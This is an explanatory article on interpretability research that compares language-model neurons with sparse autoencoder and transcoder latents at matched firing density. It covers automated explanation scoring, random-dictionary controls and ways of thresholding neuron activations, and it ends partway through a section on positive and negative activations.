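# Comparing neurons with sparse dictionary latents at equal firing density

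## Neurons, sparse dictionaries and how interpretability is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts small enough for a person to understand. In a language model, the most obvious part is the neuron. Since 2023, many researchers have preferred another unit, the latent, which belongs to a second, much wider network that they train on the model's internal activity. They usually report that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. Latents also fire much more rarely, often on fewer than one word in a thousand, while a typical neuron is nonzero on a large share of text. A unit that seldom fires may be easier to describe for that reason alone, so a few studies have reduced neurons' firing rate to about that of latents and compared the two again.

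### Neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Layer after layer adds to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), that processes every token's vector separately. In its ordinary form the block computes

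$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{out}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that enters, the $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A neuron is one coordinate of $\mathbf{h}$. If $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, then a neuron is either off or positively active, and counting how often it fires is easy.

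Many current models, Llama and Gemma among them, use a gated block instead:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{x}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{h}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The right-hand factor can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron's value can be too. Because $\sigma$ is usually a smooth function here, not a ReLU, the product is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for counting a neuron as "active". A neuron's large negative values may also occur on quite different text from its large positive ones, so some studies treat the two signs as separate units.

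Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. This works because few concepts are present at once. If that explanation is right, the units worth interpreting are directions in activation space, most of which will not line up with any single neuron.

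### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find those directions. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, and its task is to reproduce a model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ while using few hidden units at a time. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained,

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

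and training minimises, on average over the data,

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

Each coordinate of $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent (the papers often say "feature"), the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction, and the set of directions is the dictionary. The squared term penalises bad reconstructions. The other term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero on any given token. Latents fire rarely because of this penalty, which ordinary language-model training does not apply to neurons.

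A transcoder has the same kind of hidden layer but a different target. It reads the vector that enters an MLP block and predicts what the block will put out:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - (W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

An SAE redescribes the activity at one point in the model. A transcoder replaces an MLP block's whole computation with a wider and sparser one, so its latents directly substitute for the block's neurons.

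The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of units active per token. Dividing L0 by the number of units gives the mean firing density, the share of tokens on which an average unit is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 between 30 and 66 depending on the layer, so the average latent fires on roughly 0.02% to 0.05% of tokens.

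### How a language model scores an explanation

At 131,000 latents per layer, there are too many to read through by hand. The automated method in use today goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), and was first applied to neurons. OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2.

The pipeline has three steps, as in the version by Paulo and colleagues. They first ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then gave another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each in which the latent was active, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a short description of the pattern. Finally, a judge model received the description and other excerpts, and had to predict what the latent does on them. If the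 predictions are good, researchers consider the explanation good and the unit interpretable.

That last inference can be wrong. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was a poor 0.6, even though its effect on the output is easy to describe.

Three versions of the prediction test matter for comparing neurons with latents.

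In **simulation**, the judge predicts how strongly the unit fires on every token of an excerpt, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers commonly run it on a small "top-and-random" mixture of excerpts on which the unit fires most strongly and excerpts chosen at random.

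In **detection**, the judge sees whole, unmarked excerpts and says whether the unit fires anywhere in each one. The score is the share of correct answers. If the unit fires in half the excerpts, guessing gives 0.5.

In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. For the wrongly marked excerpts, EleutherAI, the research group where most of the Paulo team works, marked random tokens that did not activate the unit, matching the average number of marks in a correct excerpt. As before, the score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5.

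Paulo and colleagues illustrate the tests with a latent whose explanation is "words related to American football positions", in particular the tight end. In detection, the judge should say yes to a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no to one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the judge should accept the Gronkowski sentence if "tight end" is marked, but reject a sentence about offensive line coaches if "about" is marked, even though the sentence is about football.

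Practice varies in how to turn the answers into a number. EleutherAI used balanced accuracy, which corrects for unequal numbers of active and inactive excerpts. More recently *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scored both detection and fuzzing by AUC, the probability that the judge rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 on either scale. To check the chance levels in practice, Paulo and colleagues gave the judge explanations that belonged to other latents, and to see how high scores can go they had a person write explanations for 100 latents. These are the medians:

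| Test | What the judge predicts | Random explanation | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Strength of firing on each token (correlation) | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| Detection | Whether the unit fires in an excerpt (share right) | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones (share right) | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Detection and fuzzing scores therefore fall within a narrow range in practice. A typical latent with a careful human explanation scores around 0.75, not near 1, and a gap of 0.1 between two kinds of unit is large.

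The tests can also give the same latent very different scores. One latent in Gemma fires on verbs such as "is" in sentences like "This is needed because", and its explanation described them as verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognise the right kind of word, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear nearly everywhere and the explanation didn't specify which contexts count. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which part of the address activates it. When people rated how well explanations fitted the text, their ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

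### The comparisons that favoured latents

The claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons rests historically on three papers from 2023 and 2024.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the activations of the 512 ReLU neurons in a one-layer transformer. They excluded 460 latents that never or almost never fired. One of the authors then scored a sample of 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which was which, on a 14-point rubric covering confidence in the interpretation, its fit with the activating text and with the tokens the unit promotes, and its specificity. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about the unit.

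Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only the texts that activate them most. To avoid being misled by this, the team divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 evenly spaced intervals and drew examples from all of them. Both neurons and latents therefore had to make sense at a tenth of their maximum as well as at the top.

The automated version used similar intervals. Claude wrote an explanation from up to 49 examples, then used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each, about half of them from across the intervals. Latents again scored significantly higher than neurons. In a separate test, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

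Two details in the appendix complicate the automated result. On random text, 88% of a latent's activations were zero on average, against 54% of a neuron's, so the judge's task was rather different for the two kinds of unit. The 88% is oddly low, since the same appendix puts the typical latent's density between one token in a thousand and one in a million. The team also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, which had learned nothing, and its latents got a *higher* median automated score than the real ones. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on only a single token, which is trivial to describe. A high automated score can evidently come from a simple firing pattern, whether or not the unit reflects anything the model learned. The human annotator, however, preferred the real latents.

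In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-70M, a small open model. Their main experiment is about the residual stream, which has no neurons in the strict sense, although the paper is often cited for comparing latents with neurons. They compared 150 latents per layer with 150 units from each of several alternatives: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). For the coordinates and the random directions, they set negative values to zero. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and GPT-3.5 simulated the unit on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. Latents scored clearly higher in the early layers,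 but ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the latents' advantage had nearly disappeared in the last layer.

The paper covers actual MLP neurons only in an appendix, where the team reported "mixed success". Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired.

Cunningham and colleagues recognised that their comparison might be unfair, because a PCA direction counts as active on half of all possible inputs, while a latent is active only above a threshold. So they reran PCA and ICA, keeping only the K strongest directions on each token, with K equal to the average number of active latents. This closed only a small fraction of the gap. This early comparison at matched sparsity favoured the latents, but it did not include neurons.

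In the third paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the mean density in the smallest dictionary was below 0.03%. The residual stream collects the output of all earlier MLP blocks, so the latents might have been copies of neurons in earlier layers. To check, the team correlated a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in every preceding layer. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

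To compare interpretability, they then read through 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They also ran the automated test from *Towards Monosemanticity* on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as explainer and judge. The latents scored significantly higher on average. They also scored higher when Claude used a rubric to rate, from 0 to 3, how closely the text at each activation fitted the explanation.

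The low correlations show that most latents do not simply duplicate individual neurons, but they are weaker evidence about interpretability than they seem. A neuron that is nonzero on half of all tokens can hardly correlate strongly with a latent that fires on one in several thousand, even if the neuron's highest activations fall on the same words. The Arabic-script latent in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model is better evidence because the team also examined the neurons' strongest activations. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of that model's training text and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The team checked the top 20 examples for each neuron in the layer and found only one example in Arabic script across all neurons. At least for this concept, keeping only a neuron's strongest activations would not have recovered the latent.

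Bricken and colleagues also had some evidence that rarity by itself does not make a neuron interpretable. They trained language models whose neurons were forced to fire sparsely, in the extreme case one at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose text comes in four equally common kinds, A to D, each with its own next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so minimizing the loss leads to a neuron that mixes two meanings.

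However, the neurons in those models had to fire sparsely from the start of training, so the models may have distributed features across them differently. An ordinary neuron that fires on half of all tokens might still have a clear meaning when it fires most strongly, with the rest of its activity close to noise. None of the three papers scored MLP neurons with only their strongest activity kept, so they don't show how the neurons would have scored if they had fired as rarely as the latents.

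## Firing density and how it affects interpretability scores

To compare neurons with latents fairly, researchers need to measure how often each unit fires. If $a_i$ is a unit's activation on a random token and $t_i$ is the cut-off above which it counts as active, its firing density is

$$p_i = P(a_i > t_i)$$

L0, the average number of active units per token, is the sum of these densities. This holds even if the units tend to fire together, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages:

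$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i > t_i]\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{L_0}{n}$$

Two sets of units with the same L0 therefore have the same mean density only if they contain the same number of units. They rarely do, because dictionaries are usually much wider than the MLP layer they describe. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists the sizes of several current transcoders and of the layers they replace, and we can calculate the densities from those figures. The table follows the paper in counting each neuron as two units, one per sign.

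| Model | Latents | L0 | Mean density of latents | MLP units | Mean density of MLP units at the same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 262k | 47 | 0.018% | 20,480 | 0.23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262k | 41 | 0.016% | 43,008 | 0.10% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164k | 56 | 0.034% | 34,816 | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wide | 131k | 53 | 0.040% | 28,672 | 0.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow | 32k | 52 | 0.16% | 28,672 | 0.18% |

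If a researcher keeps the 47 strongest MLP units on each token in Gemma 3 4B, the average unit still fires about 13 times as often as the average latent. Matching the density would mean keeping only about four units per token. For the narrow Llama dictionary, matching L0 is almost the same as matching density.

The mean density can also mislead. About a third of the latents in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder never fired in Shabalin and Piotrowski's sample, and excluding them raises the mean from 0.018% to 0.027%. Density varies widely among the rest. Latents whose weights closely match a single neuron's fire more than ten times as often, on average, as other latents. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that training allows this variation because a penalty on L0 is proportional to the mean density, regardless of the spread. A dictionary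 can therefore contain a few latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens as long as others fire very rarely.

### What counts as active

For latents, the cut-off is zero. The last step of the encoder sets most of them to zero on any given token, so a latent's activations consist of a large spike at zero and a spread of positive values. Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting only whether such a unit fires would capture most of the variation in its activations. Most of their latents fired on less than 0.1% of tokens. In the dictionary with 131,000 latents per layer, 30% fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, a density below 0.002%.

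Gated neurons have no such natural cut-off. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that about one activation in 85 million is exactly zero for SwiGLU, the gated design that Llama and Qwen use, compared with 86% for squared ReLU, an ungated alternative. But most of the nonzero values in gated neurons are small. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the activations inside MLP blocks as centred on zero and roughly following a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Shabalin and Piotrowski show the same shape for a neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

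If a neuron followed a Laplace distribution exactly, the share of tokens on which its absolute activation exceeds $t$ would be

$$P(|a| > t) = e^{-t/b}$$

where $b$ is its average absolute activation. A cut-off at $b$ gives a density of 37%, one at $4.6b$ gives 1%, and one at $8.5b$ gives 0.02%, about the density of a latent. Real neurons deviate from this curve, particularly in the tails, so the exact multiples will differ. But a gated neuron can have almost any density, depending on where the researcher puts the cut-off.

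### How density enters the scores

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline sorts text into activating and non-activating excerpts, and a unit's density affects how many fall into each group. A 32-token excerpt counts as activating if the unit is nonzero on any of its tokens. If firings were independent, the share of activating excerpts for a unit with density $p$ would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which is 0.6% at a density of 0.02%, 28% at 1%, and 97% at 10%. Firings cluster in real text, so the true shares are lower. But for a gated neuron with a cut-off at exactly zero, practically every excerpt is activating, which leaves almost no non-activating excerpts for the detection test. Paulo and colleagues had this problem with a dictionary of random directions that they built as a control. Because their sampling procedure needs sparse units, they had to keep only the strongest directions on each token.

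Besides the 40 excerpts for the explainer, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts for scoring. They took ten of the activating excerpts from each decile of the unit's own nonzero activations, so an explanation has to fit weak activations as well as strong ones. But if a unit is weakly active most of the time, most of its deciles contain only weak activity.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds strongly to one concept, which appears on 0.2% of tokens. It is also weakly active on another 40% of tokens, for no particular reason, and zero on the rest. The 40 excerpts given to the explainer contain 1,280 tokens. On average, noise accounts for about 512 of the tokens marked as active, and the concept for only two or three. The explainer would probably describe the neuron as firing on miscellaneous words.

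If the explainer still finds the right description, a judge that recognises the concept perfectly would mark only about 6 of the 100 activating excerpts in the detection test as containing it, because the other 94 contain only noise. Even if 100 non-activating excerpts could be found and the judge classified them all correctly, the score would be 0.53.

A higher cut-off makes the same neuron look quite different. The table is based on the assumptions that tokens are independent and that the cut-off removes the weakest activations first.

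| Density after the cut-off | Marked tokens that show the concept | Excerpts out of 40 that contain it | Detection score of a perfect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.2% (no cut-off) | 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| 2% | 10% | 5 | 0.57 |
| 0.4% | 50% | 21 | 0.76 |
| 0.2% | 100% | 40 | 1.00 |
| 0.02% | 100% | 40 | 0.97 |

The neuron and the description are the same in every row. Even at a density of 2%, which is sparse compared with an ordinary neuron, the noise hides the concept almost completely. In the last row, the cut-off is so strict that nine out of ten occurrences of the concept count as inactive. About 6% of the non-activating excerpts then contain the concept, and the judge misclassifies them, but the score hardly falls. A cut-off that is too low therefore reduces the score far more than one that is too high, and a researcher who chooses a very strict cut-off can't tell from the score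 how much of the neuron's activity is missing.

A cut-off can't create a concept, of course. If a neuron's strongest activations fall on unrelated texts, the 40 excerpts will still be unrelated.

Simulation is less sensitive to weak noise than detection. Suppose the invented neuron activates at 10 on the concept and 1 on the noise, and that half of the test excerpts are top examples with one concept token each and half are random. A judge that predicts 10 on the concept and 0 everywhere else reaches a correlation of about 0.93 without any cut-off, although the same description scores 0.53 on detection. A large part of the reported gap between neurons and latents may therefore depend on which test the researchers used and how they sampled the excerpts.

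Weak activations can worsen the explanation even for a latent. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that fires on text about food, often leftovers. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer identified this pattern, and its description scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Given examples from the whole activation range, it produced a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54 and 0.57. This latent was an exception, since examples from the whole range gave slightly better scores overall. The team also listed the activation values next to each excerpt, which in principle lets the explainer pick out two or three strong activations among hundreds of weak ones, but this raised the median scores by only about 0.01.

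Low density also makes the non-activating examples easier for the judge. For example, a latent might fire on the word "bank" only when it means the side of a river, while its explanation just says "the word bank". If the word makes up one token in 10,000, then 100 random excerpts of 32 tokens will contain it 0.3 times on average. The judge will rarely be tested on the financial sense, so failing to specify the river sense hardly lowers the explanation's score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect it to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. They suggest taking the non-activating examples from texts that activate similar latents.

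### Whether rarity alone earns a good score

If rare units have cleaner positive examples and easier negative ones, perhaps any unit would score well if it fired rarely enough. Some of the data fits this idea. In Gemma 2 9B, latents from a 16,000-latent dictionary fire roughly eight times as often on average as latents from a 131,000-latent dictionary, and their median scores are a little lower (0.73 against 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.74 on detection). But the larger dictionary may also have better directions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of rarer firing from the effect of better directions.

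Paulo and colleagues ran a more direct test with a random dictionary. They drew 131,072 random directions of equal length and kept the 50 most active on each token, which roughly matches the L0 of the trained dictionaries. The average random direction therefore fired on 0.04% of tokens.

| Units and explanations | Fuzzing, median (middle half) | Detection, median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained latents, shuffled explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
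| Random directions, own explanations | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Trained latents, own explanations | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

Random directions score slightly above chance. Their lead over shuffled explanations is about a sixth of the trained latents' lead on fuzzing and an eighth on detection. So rarity may explain a small part of a latent's score, but most of it must come from the direction. But the firing densities match only on average. Some random directions may have fired constantly and others almost never, and Paulo and colleagues don't report the distribution of individual densities.

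Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, made a similar comparison on text from clinical trials, using layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The trained dictionary and a random one each had 65,536 units, of which Shen kept the 24 strongest per token. A third set consisted of the 4,096 coordinates of the layer's activation vector, of which Shen kept the two strongest per token. All three sets therefore had mean densities of 0.04% to 0.05%. Shen calls the coordinates "dense neurons", but they aren't MLP neurons. A language model named each unit, and a second model, given only the name, had to distinguish ten passages on which the unit was active from ten on which it was not. A name passed if the second model's answers correlated with the correct ones at 0.7 or higher.

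| Units | Names that passed, strongest passages only | Names that passed, weak to strong passages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained latents | 46% | 25% |
| Coordinates | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

One in five random directions passed when the active passages were those with the strongest activations, so testing only the top of the range can make a random direction look meaningful. The pass rate may also be higher than for typical random directions, because Shen tested only units that helped to predict whether a trial would be completed. Matching the mean firing density also guarantees little about how firing is distributed across coordinates. Only 96 of the 4,096 coordinates appeared in between 1% and 50% of the trial descriptions, which suggests that a few took most of the places in the top two and most of the others hardly ever fired.

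These experiments used a trained language model and a random dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. The models came from the Pythia family and ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings (the table that turns each token into its initial vector). Another version used the model before its first training step. The SAEs were 64 times as wide as the activation vector and kept 32 latents per token, and the team scored 100 latents from each SAE.

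In small models, the trained version had higher fuzzing scores than the randomized versions. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores overlapped.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which the model kept its trained weights but each token's embedding was replaced with a fresh random vector every time the token appeared. The SAEs for this control had the same number of active latents per token as the others, yet their latents scored near chance. This is strong evidence that firing rarely isn't enough to earn a latent a high score. In the randomized models, each word still has a consistent vector, which an SAE can learn to detect. Latents from those models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which are easy to describe. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as would be expected if they represented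 more abstract concepts, but the fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference. The researchers suggest that language is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that random layers preserve or even sharpen this structure. Their toy models support both possibilities but don't settle which matters more.

The control with random directions in a trained model shows that rare firing alone doesn't usually make a unit interpretable, so dictionary training contributes something beyond sparsity. The control with dictionaries trained on random models shows that this contribution can consist of finding simple patterns in the text, even if the model has learned nothing. Neurons don't have a comparable advantage, because nothing in a language model's training rewards them for being easy to describe or for firing rarely. If latents outscore neurons of the same density, the latents' directions are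 probably easier to describe, but they aren't necessarily closer to the model's computation.

### Weighting scores by frequency

Density also affects how researchers should average the scores. Most studies sample units at random and give each one the same weight, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires on every tenth. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting a second average, in which each latent's score $s_i$ is weighted by its density:

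$$S_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the firings in a text, which is closer to what a researcher sees when looking up the active latents in a sentence.

They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad dictionary in which most latents each detect one specific pair of words, and only a small group of other latents reconstructs the activations. Suppose 100,000 word-pair latents each score 0.9 and fire on 0.01% of tokens, while 1,000 others each score 0.5 and fire on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.90. But on a typical token, about 10 word-pair latents and 500 of the others are active, so the weighted average is 0.51.

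In Smith and colleagues' experiments on dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the plain averages showed no clear pattern. The weighted averages mostly fell as L0 rose, and within dictionaries at every sparsity level, latents that fired more often tended to score lower. The team then added a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's density. It removed most of the latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and made reconstruction slightly worse, and the weighted scores tended to improve. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was real progress, because the penalty might have split each uninterpretable latent into several that fired less often but were just as hard to interpret.

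## Ways to give neurons the firing density of latents

A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so making it fire as rarely as a latent requires discarding most of its activations. Researchers can keep the strongest neurons on each token, keep the strongest activations of each neuron, or apply the same cut-off to a whole layer. These methods can all produce the same average density, but they keep different activations.

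### Setting the cut-off

Top-k thresholding works on one token at a time. If $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$, and the layer has $n$ neurons, then

$$\tilde{a}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} a_{i,t} & \text{if } a_{i,t} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of } a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As long as at least $k$ neurons are positive, every token has exactly $k$ active neurons, so L0 is $k$ and the mean density is $k/n$. The densities of individual neurons can still differ a lot, because a neuron whose activations are usually large may be in the top $k$ on most tokens, while one with small activations may never be. Most of the language-model studies use this method, including those by Paulo and colleagues, Shabalin and Piotrowski, and Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*,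 2025).

Ye and colleagues checked that top-k doesn't select the same few neurons every time. With $k = 10$, 98.4% of the 9,216 neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B were active at least once in a sample of 4 million tokens. But a single activation is enough for a neuron to count, and the average neuron in that sample has thousands. Some neurons probably do fire far more often than average. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the eight neurons that fired most often before grouping a neuron's activations by which other neurons were active at the same time.

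Quantile thresholding works on one neuron at a time. Each neuron gets its own cut-off $t_i$, chosen so that

$$P(a_i > t_i) = p$$

and the researcher sets everything below it to zero. Every neuron then fires on the same share of tokens. L0 is $np$ on average but varies from token to token, and some tokens may have no active neurons at all. The cut-offs have to come from a large sample of text. At a density of 0.02%, 10 million tokens leave 2,000 activations per neuron above the cut-off, but 100,000 tokens leave only 20, too few to place the cut-off precisely.

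Quantile thresholding also gives every neuron the same density, which a fair comparison doesn't require. Latents differ widely in density, and we have no reason to expect a neuron for commas to fire as often as a neuron for a rare surname. If both must fire on 0.02% of tokens, the comma neuron will miss nearly all commas, and the surname neuron may have to fire on some unrelated tokens. Pairing each neuron with a randomly chosen latent and using that latent's density as the neuron's $p$ would give the two groups the same spread of densities as well as the same mean.

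The simplest method is a single cut-off $t$ for all neurons in a layer, with $t$ chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i > t) = p$$

This fixes only the mean density. Both the number of active neurons per token and the density of each neuron can vary.

The next table shows the activations of four invented neurons on six tokens. Each method keeps 12 of the 24 activations, a mean density of 50%. The letter k marks activations that top-k thresholding keeps with $k = 2$, q marks those that quantile thresholding keeps (the top three for each neuron), and c marks those above a common cut-off of 3.5.

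| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (k, q, c) | 9 (k, c) | 8 (k, c) | 11 (k, q, c) | 3 (k) | 10 (k, q, c) |
| B | 7 (k, q, c) | 6 (k, q, c) | 1 | 5 (k, q, c) | 0.5 | 4 (c) |
| C | 6 (q, c) | 1 | 7 (k, q, c) | 1 | 2 (k) | 5 (k, q, c) |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 (q) | 0.3 | 0.8 (q) | 0.7 (q) |

Top-k and quantile thresholding agree on only eight activations. Top-k discards neuron C's activation of 6 on token 1, where A and B are stronger, but keeps its activation of 2 on token 5, where almost nothing else is active. An explainer model would be given token 5 as an example of what C responds to, although C is stronger on token 1. Quantile thresholding avoids this error, but it keeps D's activation of 0.7 and discards A's activation of 9. That is the right choice if D is a useful neuron with a small scale, but if D is mostly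 noise, the result is a noisy unit that fires as often as the others.

| Method | Active neurons per token | Densities of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 2 on every token | 100%, 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Quantile | 1 to 3 | 50% each |
| Common cut-off | 0 to 3 | 83%, 67%, 50%, 0% |

Dictionaries become sparse in similar ways. A TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead selected the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. This fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary from token to token, much as a common cut-off does. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a separate cut-off for each latent but doesn't force the latents to have equal densities. Bussmann and colleagues found that letting the number of active latents vary improved reconstruction in GPT-2 Small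 and Gemma 2 2B at the same average sparsity. Comparing top-k neurons with JumpReLU latents, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did on Gemma 3, may therefore put the neurons at a small disadvantage, at least when the test depends on how well the active units reproduce the layer's output.

### The value of k that matches a dictionary

Setting the neurons' mean density under top-k thresholding, $k/n$, equal to that of a dictionary with $M$ latents, $L_0/M$, gives

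$$k = \frac{n \times L_0}{M}$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. Matching the firing density of a dictionary with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 45 requires about five active neurons per token ($14{,}336 \times 45 / 131{,}072 \approx 4.9$).

This makes the average neuron fire as rarely as the average latent, but each token now has five active neurons and 45 active latents. Matching density is better than matching L0 for scoring how easy single units are to describe, because density determines which excerpts count as activating. L0 matters more if the aim is to describe everything a layer does on a token with a limited number of units.

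The formula sometimes gives values that top-k thresholding can't use. Qwen 3 1.7B has 6,144 neurons per layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a transcoder for it with about 164,000 latents and an L0 of 19. The matching $k$ is 0.7, less than one neuron per token. Rounding it up to 1 makes the neurons fire 40% more densely than the latents. A quantile or layer-wide cut-off can produce any density.

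The count $M$ should exclude latents that never fire. For the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, excluding them raises the matching $k$ from 3.7 to 5.5 (counting each neuron as two units, one per sign). Similarly, if researchers score only latents with some minimum number of activations, they should calculate the density from those latents.

Researchers have not set $k$ by this formula. Shabalin and Piotrowski used values of 32, 64 and 128, which make the neurons fire more often than the latents for nearly all of their dictionaries. Ye and colleagues used 10 in their main experiments, but matching their Gemma 2 2B transcoder would have required about 50, so their neurons fired less often than the latents.

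### Positive and negative activations

Suppose four gated neurons have activations of −9, 7, 3 and 1 on some token, and $k$ is 2. Ranking by value keeps the 7 and the 3, while ranking by absolute value keeps the −9 and the 7. The choice hardly matters in ungated models such as GPT-2, because their activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17.

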